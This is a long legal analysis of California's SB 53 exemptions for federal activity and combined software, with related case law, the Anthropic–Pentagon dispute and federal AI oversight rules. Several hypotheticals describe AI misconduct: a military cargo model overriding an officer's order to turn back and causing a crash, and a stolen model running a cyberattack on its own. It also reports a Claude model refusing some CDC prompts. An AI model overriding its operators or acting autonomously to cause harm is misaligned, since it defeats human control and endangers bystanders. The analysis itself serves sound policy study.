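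Suppose the Navy buys a custom model under a contract that forbids the developer from revealing that the model exists. Supplying the model to the Navy counts as deployment under SB 53, so the developer would normally have to publish its release date and intended uses. The contract's secrecy clause, rather than the federal-activity exemption, removes this duty, because the developer cannot publish these details without revealing the model. The developer must still maintain its safety framework, which can cover the model without naming it.

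SB 1047 had a similar clause, but the California Legislature added that the bill's duties would continue to apply to any use of a model outside a federal contract, even if a federal agency had already trained or used the model. SB 53 omits this sentence, which could matter if the Navy bought a model that was also on sale to the public and forbade the developer to disclose certain test results. SB 1047 would still have applied in full to the public release. Under SB 53, the developer could argue that publishing the results for any customer would break its contract with the Navy.

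SB 53 does not require the agency to have a security reason for its contract terms, so a developer could ask for a secrecy clause that suited the developer's interests. A court might be suspicious of a term with no federal purpose, but section 5(d) does not require the court to disregard it.

The FRONTIER Act has no contract clause and relies on its provisions for delayed publication and redaction. States that copy California's definition of catastrophic risk also copy the federal-activity exemption it contains, but not the contract clause, which is in a different part of SB 53.

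### Lawsuits against the government and its suppliers

People generally cannot sue the federal government without its consent. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress allowed many lawsuits over the negligence of federal employees, with some exceptions. The discretionary-function exception bars claims over policy judgements, such as how to balance safety against cost. It would probably cover an agency's choice of one AI model over another. It would not cover a failure to run a test that the agency's rules require, because the employee had no choice to make. The combatant-activities exception bars claims arising from the military's combat activities in wartime.

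In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court added a rule that troops cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their military service. The case concerned a soldier who died in a barracks fire and two others whom Army surgeons had allegedly treated carelessly. Task & Purpose's *Military contractors no longer have ‘immunity’ to lawsuits brought by troops* notes that *Hencely* did not change this rule.

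Private suppliers have much less protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward instead of inward. The government's contract had required an outward-opening hatch. The Supreme Court reasoned that if suppliers had to pay for design decisions that the government had made, state law would interfere with those decisions. It held that federal law blocks such a lawsuit if three conditions are met:

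- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court added the last condition because suppliers might otherwise gain protection by hiding what they knew.

The defence usually fails if the government bought a standard product or its specifications did not address the alleged defect. In an example that *Hencely* repeats from *Boyle*, the government specifies only an air conditioner's cooling capacity, so the manufacturer can meet the contract and still include a safety feature that state law requires. Agencies that buy AI models may often be in the same position, because they can specify how accurate a model must be but rarely determine how the developer trains it.

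*Hencely* arose from a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan that killed five people and wounded 17. The bomber worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a company that ran services on the base. Winston Hencely, a soldier injured in the attack, sued Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber. Lower courts dismissed the case because Fluor was supporting combat operations under military command. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three because Fluor had allegedly violated the military's instructions.

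In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that federal law displaces any state law that "substantially interferes" with the government's power to wage war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. troops may sue military contractors for their injuries, Supreme Court rules* (2026). He also had a practical concern that a jury might second-guess the Army's decision to approve the bomber's employment despite knowing of his past links to the Taliban. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Refuses to Extend ‘Battlefield Preemption’ Defense* points out that Fluor can still argue that the government approved some of the conduct at issue. An AI supplier could make the same argument if military officers had reviewed its model and accepted its faults.

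### A model that misdirects an aircraft

Suppose a California company supplies a frontier model that flies unmanned cargo aircraft for the Air Force. During a peacetime flight, the model sends an aircraft off course, and it crashes into a block of flats, killing 60 people.

If the model only misread its position, the danger is probably not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even without the exemption. The model did not evade anyone's control or help anyone make a weapon. A human pilot who made the same mistake might be guilty of manslaughter, but manslaughter is not on SB 53's list of crimes.

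The case is different if an officer ordered the aircraft to turn back and the model overrode the order, because the model then evaded its user's control. The company would argue that the exemption applies because the Air Force was conducting a lawful flight. The attorney general would reply that the danger came from the model overriding the order, which was not a government activity. The attorney general's argument is better, for the reason already given. In any case, the company must report a loss of control that causes death, unless doing so would strictly conflict with its contract.

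The victims' families could sue the company whether or not the exemption applied. To use the *Boyle* defence, the company would have to show that the Air Force had approved reasonably precise specifications for how the model responded to orders. It could not show this if the Air Force had bought a standard model. If the specifications required the model to obey every order to turn back, the company would fail the second condition, because the model did not conform to them. The defence would be strongest if the Air Force had told the company to make the model ignore orders from unverified sources, and the model had ignored the officer for that reason.

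The families could also try to sue the government. The combatant-activities exception would not apply to a peacetime cargo flight, but the discretionary-function exception might bar claims over the Air Force's decision to let a model fly the aircraft. If some of the dead were airmen on duty, *Feres* would probably prevent their families from suing the government, but not from suing the company.

The *Boyle* defence requires a company to disclose the dangers it knows of, but the federal-activity exemption does not. Suppose the company's tests had shown that the model ignored orders to turn back in 3 of 1,000 simulated flights. If it hid this result from the Air Force, it would lose the *Boyle* defence. If it successfully claimed the exemption, it would not have to assess the danger under SB 53. A company that never ran the test might be better off in court, because judges have generally required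 suppliers to warn only about dangers they actually knew of.

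## Which dangers from government use of AI remain, and what other rules cover them?

Lawful federal activity has caused mass harm before, and the federal-activity exemption would leave comparable harm from AI outside the safety statutes. Other federal rules require agencies to assess the risks of some AI systems before using them, but none of these rules provides compensation for victims. Civilian agencies must also publish part of what they find. The rules for weapons and intelligence are mostly internal policies that officials can waive or rewrite.

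### Nuclear tests in Nevada

Between 1951 and 1962 the US government exploded about 100 nuclear weapons in the open air at a test site in Nevada. Congress had authorised the weapons programme, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, assured people living downwind that they were safe. Fallout drifted over farms and towns in Nevada, Utah and Arizona. Later estimates put the number of extra thyroid cancers across the country in the tens of thousands, with a very wide margin of error.

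In *Allen v. United States*, almost 1,200 people sued over about 500 deaths and illnesses. A federal judge tried 24 of the claims and in 1984 found the government liable for some of them because it had failed to measure the fallout properly and to warn people about simple precautions. An appeals court reversed the judgment in 1987. It held that deciding how much to warn the public was a policy choice, so the discretionary-function exception barred the claims even if officials had chosen carelessly. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

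Almost 40 years after the first test, Congress apologised in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 and offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties during the tests and later developed one of the listed cancers. They did not have to prove that fallout had caused the disease, which would have been impossible in most individual cases. Congress was free not to offer this compensation, and it let the programme lapse in 2024. It revived the programme in July 2025, raising the payments to $100,000 and covering a larger area.

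The Nevada tests support Luskin's point that lawful federal conduct can still endanger health, but deleting SB 53's exemption would not by itself bring a similar case under the statute. SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, and the harm in Nevada came from about 100 explosions over 11 years. Injuries that a government AI system caused slowly, through thousands of small errors, would not count either, so the exemption matters more for sudden disasters.

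### WannaCry and NotPetya

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a program for breaking into Windows computers. Security researchers and former officials attribute the program to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

In May attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, which locked users out of more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel appointments. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. In June the NotPetya attack started in Ukraine and spread to companies around the world. The two governments attributed it to the Russian military, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya used EternalBlue, but it also spread through hacked accounting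 software and stolen passwords.

A frontier model could escape from an agency in the same way. Suppose that foreign hackers copy a model's weights from an NSA data centre and the stolen copy then carries out a cyberattack on its own, causing $2 billion of damage but no injuries. The danger came from the theft and the attack, and neither was an activity of the federal government, so SB 53's exemption should not apply. The developer might argue that it applies because the NSA held the model lawfully, but then the exemption would cover almost any crime committed with stolen federal property. The developer also "deployed" the model when it supplied it to the agency, and theft from a customer is foreseeable, so the developer's safety framework should probably cover the danger.

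The answer affects whether anyone must report the attack. Since nobody was hurt, the developer in this example would have to report only if the damage came from a catastrophic risk, and the exemption would rule that out. Even if the exemption didn't apply, the agency might classify the theft and never tell the developer. The agency itself has no duty to report to California.

The developer's claim would be stronger if the NSA had used the model to write an attack program and thieves had stolen only the program. The NSA would then have created the dangerous software in a lawful operation, as it apparently did with EternalBlue. A court might still treat the theft as the source of the risk, but the developer would be one step further from that risk.

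A stolen model would also be harder to deal with than EternalBlue. Microsoft patched the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, which protected computers that installed the patch. A developer has no comparable way to disable a copy of its model on somebody else's computers. After the 2017 attacks, the White House published the rules of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies decide whether to keep a software flaw secret or tell the manufacturer. That process might cover a flaw that a model discovers, but it does not cover the security of the model itself.

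### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Until 2026, a developer could limit dangerous government use through its contracts, even where no statute did, and Anthropic tried to do so. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

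In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans.

On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, extended this demand to every contract for AI services. Its memorandum ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language within 180 days, by early July. At a meeting on 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first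 implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that the company was essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

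The Pentagon denied wanting to use AI in the ways Anthropic feared. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The argument was mainly about who should decide how the military uses the technology. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the administration, Thayer (2026) objected to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of technology that a mission depends on.

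The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction in March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported her writing that the Pentagon could have stopped using Claude if it was worried about the chain of command. On 27 August she gave Anthropic final judgment on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company's public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misused a statute aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She permanently blocked the designation under that statute, but MeriTalk notes that her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

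In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, while the case continued. The court was reluctant to manage military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation.

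*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains how both rulings can stand. The appeals court held that the procurement statute requires only a reasonable fear that the product will fail. It did not dispute that the statute in the California case requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought both statutes require malice.

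The judges also disagreed about how much control Anthropic has over Claude. Lin found that the company could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, could not see the military's prompts, and could enforce its usage policy only as a contract. The appeals court stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Both descriptions can be true, because training can make a model refuse a request even though a contract term can't stop it in the middle of an operation. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The appeals court counted such refusals as evidence of risk, while Lin noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that the agency was not using the version built for national-security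 work.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own contracts, but it cannot enforce the wider ban on contractors' business with Anthropic. Lin's ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon was close to replacing Claude in its classified work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. The request was still pending in late November,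 according to the latest reports.

Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons or AI surveillance are safe. Even if Anthropic wins every remaining appeal, the Pentagon could still buy a model from a company that doesn't ask for limits on how it is used.

### Why "lawful" carries so much weight

Under an "any lawful use" contract, the supplier can't forbid a use that is dangerous but legal. When the federal government is the user, SB 53 also doesn't require the supplier to assess the danger, because the use is lawful.

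The law leaves the military considerable freedom. As Defense One (2026) explained, under the January memorandum a use of AI has to meet only the general legal standard for force, not a special, higher one. The law of war requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, but no federal statute bans autonomous weapons as such. A weapon that could not tell a soldier from a farmer would be unlawful, but a weapon could be much more reliable than that and still fall short of what a cautious engineer would approve. Anthropic's objection concerned weapons in that range.

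Surveillance raises a similar problem. Parnell's statement that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal offers limited reassurance, because "mass surveillance" has no legal definition. Agencies have bought commercial records, such as phone location data, without a warrant. If a model combined millions of these records into profiles of named people, government lawyers might consider each purchase legal, even though most people would call the result mass surveillance. Even without the exemption, SB 53 would not count such surveillance as a catastrophic risk, because it doesn't kill anyone or destroy property.

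If executive-branch lawyers interpret the law more broadly, an "any lawful use" contract allows any use they newly consider lawful without further negotiation, whereas a contract that names forbidden uses would still forbid them.

Other developers have also set limits. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out using its AI to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such limits are hard to reconcile with an order that every contract allow any lawful use. The Pentagon may have made an exception, or it may read the limits as banning only what the law already bans, in which case they add little protection.

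The exemption probably has less effect on ordinary combat than on weapons research. A lawful killing in battle is not murder, so a lawful strike carried out by a model would usually fall outside SB 53's list of incidents even without the exemption. But if government physicists use a model to design a nuclear warhead, the model gives expert-level assistance with one of the listed weapons. The exemption may then be the only reason the developer can ignore the danger.

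### Rules for weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each shot. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and the department must test them under realistic conditions. The deputy secretary may waive the senior review if the military need is urgent.

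The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or unarmed vehicles, so it would not require a review of an autonomous hacking agent. It also would not require one for the unmanned cargo aircraft in the earlier example, although its crash into a block of flats could kill as many people as a bomb.

The 2023 directive appears to still be in force. The January memorandum does not mention it, but the Department of War ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with the new strategy. It also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not found in a statute, arguably including the directive's. The memorandum calls for the newest models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release, though a careful review could easily take longer. It also directs officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

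Nuclear weapons have a stricter rule. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using them. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence act it passed the following month, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. A later administration can replace the posture review on its own but would need Congress to repeal the statute.

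These commitments address one terrible outcome but not others. A model could still misread a radar signal and give the human making the decision a false warning of incoming missiles. The commitments don't require anyone to publish an assessment of that danger.

### Rules for other federal AI

Civilian agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 to replace a Biden-era version. The memorandum applies special rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the operators and keep appropriate human oversight. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but the agency must publish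 a summary of its waivers. Most agencies must also publish an annual list of their uses of AI.

If air traffic controllers adopted a model to keep aircraft apart, these rules would probably require an impact assessment. In this respect they are stricter than SB 53, which requires a developer to plan only for disasters above the law's thresholds. But the public list does not have to include the assessment, so outsiders may learn that a system exists without learning how it might fail.

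The memorandum excludes AI in national security systems, and the duty to publish a list does not apply to the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. The definition of a national security system, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also had to consider, includes systems for intelligence work, systems for military command and control, and equipment that is integral to a weapon, so the strictest public rules do not cover the most serious military uses.

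President Biden tried to fill this gap in October 2024 with a national security memorandum on AI and an accompanying framework. The framework prohibited some uses, including removing human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions. For other high-impact uses, it required agencies to assess risks, test the systems and keep an inventory. Most of this work could stay classified. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025 and ordered a review of the measures agencies had taken under it. The framework falls within that review, and it is uncertain how far agencies still follow it.

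| Rule or overseer | Must someone assess the risk before use? | Must anyone publish the result? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, for many autonomous weapons | No | Appears to be in force, but open to waiver |
| Nuclear human-control policy | No | No | The 2024 statutory policy stands unless Congress repeals it |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for high-impact civilian uses | Only a list of uses and summaries of waivers | Appears to be in force |
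| 2024 national security framework | Yes, for high-impact uses | Mostly no | Uncertain since the 2025 review |
| Inspectors general | No | Often, except for classified findings | In force |
| Congressional committees | No | Only if they choose to | In force |

None of these rules gives victims a right to compensation, though Congress allows the Pentagon to make voluntary payments to civilians whom its operations have harmed abroad. Otherwise, victims depend on the limited right to sue the government or on a special law like the one for Nevada.

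### Inspectors general and Congress

Inspectors general investigate their own departments and report to both Congress and the department's head. They can obtain classified records and often publish their findings. The Pentagon's inspector general could examine whether officials had skipped a weapons review, for example. But the secretary of defence can stop an investigation that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence if he considers this necessary for national security. He must then tell Congress why. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

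Congressional committees have stronger powers, since they can demand documents, question officials under oath and withhold funding. Until 2029, Congress also requires annual reports to its defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A committee can ask about an unreported use only if it has some reason to suspect one.

Congress may oversee government use of AI more actively when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats' plans include inquiries into federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools. A new bipartisan House caucus also intends to assess the causes of AI malfunctions and inform Congress's response. The caucus cannot compel testimony, so it will depend on contacts in government and industry unless a committee helps.

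### The case for secret oversight

Defenders of the exemption can argue that these bodies are better suited to military risks than a state disclosure law is. California's Office of Emergency Services has no particular expertise in weapons, and a published account of how a military model fails could help an enemy defeat it. The developer may also know little about how the military uses its model. Cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each new version of Anthropic's model before the military used it, and Anthropic could not see what soldiers asked the model. A company without that information cannot assess a particular operation well.

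When oversight is secret, officials who want a programme to succeed may also control the evidence about its dangers. In 1953 thousands of sheep died downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests. Their owners sued, and lost in 1956 after government experts denied that radiation was responsible. In 1982, after Congress had brought more documents to light, the same judge found that the government had deceived his court. An appeals court rejected that finding, so the alleged deception remains disputed, but the ranchers had spent more than 20 years without records they needed to test the government's account.

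In the recent Anthropic litigation, for example, the Pentagon's risk assessment was a four-page memorandum warning that the company might have hidden access to its models. The government backed away from that claim when Anthropic challenged it in court. Anthropic got this correction because it had the money and the motive to sue. People living near a military base have no similar opportunity to examine an assessment of a model that flies aircraft over their homes, and they may not know that the assessment exists.

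Repealing the exemption in SB 53 would require the developer to assess the dangers it could foresee, even if national security kept parts of the assessment out of the published version. It would not provide access to the Pentagon's files. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing, though it had no legal duty to do so. Another company could sell a similar model without ever investigating whether it was reliable enough for that use. If people later died, SB 53 as it stands would not have required that company to create any record for a court to examine.

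## When does a model "materially contribute" to harm done with other software?

A language model by itself only produces text or other data. It needs other software to move a valve, send an email or break into a network, so almost every cyberattack or physical accident involving a model also involves other software. If combining a model with other software were enough for the combined-software exemption, SB 53's rule on autonomous cyberattacks would cover almost nothing. The exemption therefore depends on whether the model materially contributed to the harm. Product liability and the law of causation offer several possible meanings for "materially contributed".

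### Products that merely contain a model

The exemption is evidently meant to keep developers from being held responsible for a product merely because it contains their model. For example, if a refinery's valve program fails, the developer of the chatbot that drafts the refinery's emails should not be responsible. BSA, a software trade group, raised the problem early, objecting in June 2024 that SB 1047 tied developers' duties to vague concepts of harm, including harm from models that other companies had created.

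Encode, an advocacy group that defended New York's RAISE Act, rejected a comparison between foundation models and electricity or motors. It argued that electricity and motors mostly cause harm far downstream, in a form that doesn't resemble their original design, unlike the dangers the bill covers. This answer is persuasive for a model that breaks into a network by itself, because the damage comes from an ability the developer trained. For the refinery, BSA's complaint is still persuasive, since the model's abilities had nothing to do with the explosion.

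Developers also know little about what their customers build. Governor Kathy Hochul's memo on signing the RAISE Act, reproduced in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, addressed this problem in incident reports. If an unaffiliated company had modified a model, the developer's report could describe the limits of what the developer knew. This is milder than an exemption because it excuses the developer's ignorance but keeps the danger within the law.

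### The component parts doctrine

Product liability law has long had a rule for companies that make parts of other companies' products. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set it out in section 5 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which many courts follow. The seller of a component is liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations:

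- the component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm;
- the seller substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Otherwise, the company that designed the finished product is responsible. Without this rule, a switch maker would need to hire experts on every machine that might contain its switches and second-guess customers who understood their own machines better. According to the Restatement's commentary, a supplier does not substantially participate merely by building a part to the buyer's specifications or by giving technical advice about it.

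California's Supreme Court applied similar principles in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012). Patrick O'Neil served on an aircraft carrier in the 1960s and died decades later of a cancer that asbestos causes. His family sued the makers of the ship's pumps and valves. The Navy had used asbestos insulation and seals with this equipment, but other companies had made the asbestos parts O'Neil was exposed to. The court ruled for the pump and valve makers. It held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use of the two. The manufacturers were not liable merely because they could foresee the use of asbestos with their equipment.

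The court distinguished an earlier California case, *Tellez-Cordova v. Campbell-Hausfeld* (2004), in which an appeals court let an injured worker sue the makers of power tools used to grind and sand metal. Other companies made the abrasive discs, but the tools had no function without them, and normal use of the tools inevitably produced toxic dust. In *O'Neil*, the valves did not need asbestos to work and did nothing to release its dust.

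In the refinery, a frontier model is like the valve, because the explosion would have happened the same way if the staff had typed their own emails. A model that chooses targets and operates hacking software is closer to the grinding tool, because its own action produces the damage. The comparison with the grinder is imperfect, since hacking is not the model's only purpose, but *O'Neil* also covers a product that itself contributes substantially to the harm.

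A developer might also count as a participant in designing the whole product. Selling access to a standard model would seldom be enough, but sending engineers to connect the model to a customer's control systems might be. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a similar theory to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The judge found that the boy's mother had adequately alleged that Google was a component manufacturer that had helped integrate its language model into another company's chatbot, but did not decide whether the allegation was true.

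Some legislators would instead base responsibility on who changed the product. The *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Rachel Ventura introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February, would make a company that deploys an AI system liable as its developer if the company makes a "material and substantial change" to it. European Union law expressly holds manufacturers of defective components, including software, liable.

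The component parts doctrine usually requires a defect in the component before its maker is liable, but SB 53's exemption does not mention defects. Suppose a model works as its developer designed it, and a customer builds it into an unsafe weapon-control system. The doctrine may protect the developer because the model was sound. Under SB 53, the developer can't rely on that, because a model can contribute materially to a disaster while working as designed.

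But the doctrine does help with parts that are necessary to a product and irrelevant to its failure. A car cannot crash at speed without an engine, yet nobody would blame a working engine when the brakes fail. Likewise, a drone might need a model to fly, but crash because a separate program misread the battery level. A court would probably treat the model as a background condition of the crash, and the exemption would apply.

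### What the clause adds to the definition

The exemption may add nothing except emphasis, because the definition of catastrophic risk in AGORA's copy of SB 53 already requires a material contribution.

The overlap is almost complete, but the definition concerns the developer's activities, while the exemption concerns the model. Suppose a developer sells a robot-control package that includes a frontier model and an ordinary program for managing batteries. During one incident, the model ignores an order from its user, and the battery program separately starts a fire that kills 60 people. The developer's deployment of the package arguably contributed to the deaths, but the model did not. The exemption would then determine the outcome, though few real cases are likely to look like this.

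The wording is also awkward to apply when planning. The definition covers what a developer's activities "will" contribute to, while the exemption applies if the model "did not" contribute. A developer writing a safety framework is considering harm that has not happened, so it cannot know whether its model contributed. The past tense suits decisions made after an event, such as whether a fatal accident was the materialisation of a catastrophic risk.

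Legislators sometimes add a redundant clause to reassure people who fear a broad reading, and that seems the best explanation for this exemption. A developer could argue that the exemption must demand more than the definition, because courts try to give every clause some effect. On that reading, the model would have to be the main cause once other software is involved. This argument is weak because the same words appear a few lines apart, and courts presume that repeated words in a statute keep their meaning. It would also exempt many autonomous cyberattacks, since attackers' tools and the victim's own faulty software are often important causes too.

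Material contribution is part of both the definition and the exemption, which also makes it unclear who has to prove it. In a penalty case, California's attorney general would normally have to prove that a danger met the definition, while a company that relies on an exemption normally has to prove that it applies. A court would probably make the attorney general prove material contribution, because otherwise the company would have to disprove part of the state's case.

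The same problem exists in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Shortly before the signing, the law firm Akerman listed "materially contribute" among several ambiguous terms in the bill. It still expected a constitutional challenge for vagueness to be difficult to win, because courts tolerate general language more in civil regulation than in criminal law.

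### But-for causes and substantial factors

The most familiar legal test of causation is the but-for test, under which an act causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would use this test for another of the bill's exclusions, for harm unconnected with the developer's acts. The summary did not apply the test to combined software.

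California's courts normally use a different formula. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a drowning case, the state's Supreme Court told judges to stop giving juries a confusing instruction on "proximate cause" and instead ask them to decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), an asbestos case, the court explained that the contribution must be more than negligible or theoretical. A substantial factor need not be the largest cause.

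The substantial-factor and but-for tests usually give the same result. California's standard jury instruction provides that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. But judges leave out that sentence when two independent causes were each enough to produce the harm. The classic example is two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have destroyed it. Under a strict but-for test, neither fire caused the loss, a result courts have long rejected.

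"Materially contribute" is closer to the substantial-factor test than to the but-for test. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court interpreted a drug law that imposed a longer sentence when death "results from" a drug. A man had died after taking heroin with several other drugs, and experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. The Court held that "results from" requires a but-for cause, and pointed out that Congress could have written "contributes to". The House text of the FRONTIER Act uses a form of "contribute", so a federal court could reasonably accept something less than a but-for cause.

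English law gives the phrase a similar meaning. In *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker had inhaled harmful dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one. The House of Lords held that a contribution is material unless it is so small that a court would disregard it. California's courts need not follow that decision, but SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally, which also favours a low threshold.

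"Material" and "substantial" are near synonyms in ordinary English, and nothing in the text indicates which would be the higher standard. A developer could still argue that California's legislators knew the standard term, "substantial factor", and avoided it, perhaps because they meant to require more.

### How SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act handled causation

The exclusion in California's enrolled SB 1047 applied a narrower test of whether the model had added materially to "the other software's ability" to do harm. That wording works well when a model changes the software. A model that rewrites a harmless program so that it can disable a power station has plainly added to the program's ability.

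The wording works less well when a model only operates the software. A network scanner has the same functions whether an expert, an amateur or a model runs it. On a narrow reading, the model adds nothing to the scanner's ability, so even harm from an attack that the model directs from beginning to end would be excluded. On a broader reading, a tool's ability to cause a particular harm depends partly on having a competent operator. The broader reading makes more sense, partly because SB 1047 also counted a copy of a covered model "combined with other software" as a derivative of that model and gave developers duties for derivatives too. SB 53 avoids the dispute by referring directly to the harm.

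New York's original RAISE Act had no exemption for combined software. It had a rule for human wrongdoers instead, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). If an "intervening human actor" inflicted the harm, the harm counted as a result of the developer's activities only if three conditions were met:

- those activities were "a substantial factor in bringing about the harm";
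- the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of them;
- it could reasonably have been prevented or mitigated through "alternative design, or security measures, or safety protocols".

These conditions applied only if a person inflicted the harm. If a model attacked a hospital by itself, the developer could not use this rule, even if the model used ordinary hacking tools.

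The word "probable" could have led courts to different conclusions, depending on whether they considered one customer at a time or the whole user base. If one user in 10 million attempts a terrible crime, any particular customer is very unlikely to do so, but a company with 300 million users should expect about 30 attempts. Considering the whole user base makes more sense for a law about releasing a product to the public.

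Hochul signed this text in December 2025 after reaching an agreement to amend it. The replacement bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops all three conditions. It keeps a clause that lets a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" is responsible for a harm, but the clause does not specify when that argument succeeds.

The original act also required a developer to describe how it tested whether its model could "be combined with other software" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. SB 1047 required tests to cover later modifications, including giving a model access to tools. Neither SB 53 nor New York's replacement expressly requires tests of combinations, although a thorough assessment of catastrophic risk would need them. The FRONTIER Act comes slightly closer by treating a significant change in how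 a developer deploys a model, such as a new feature, as a "substantial modification" if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary.

### A model and tools that succeed together

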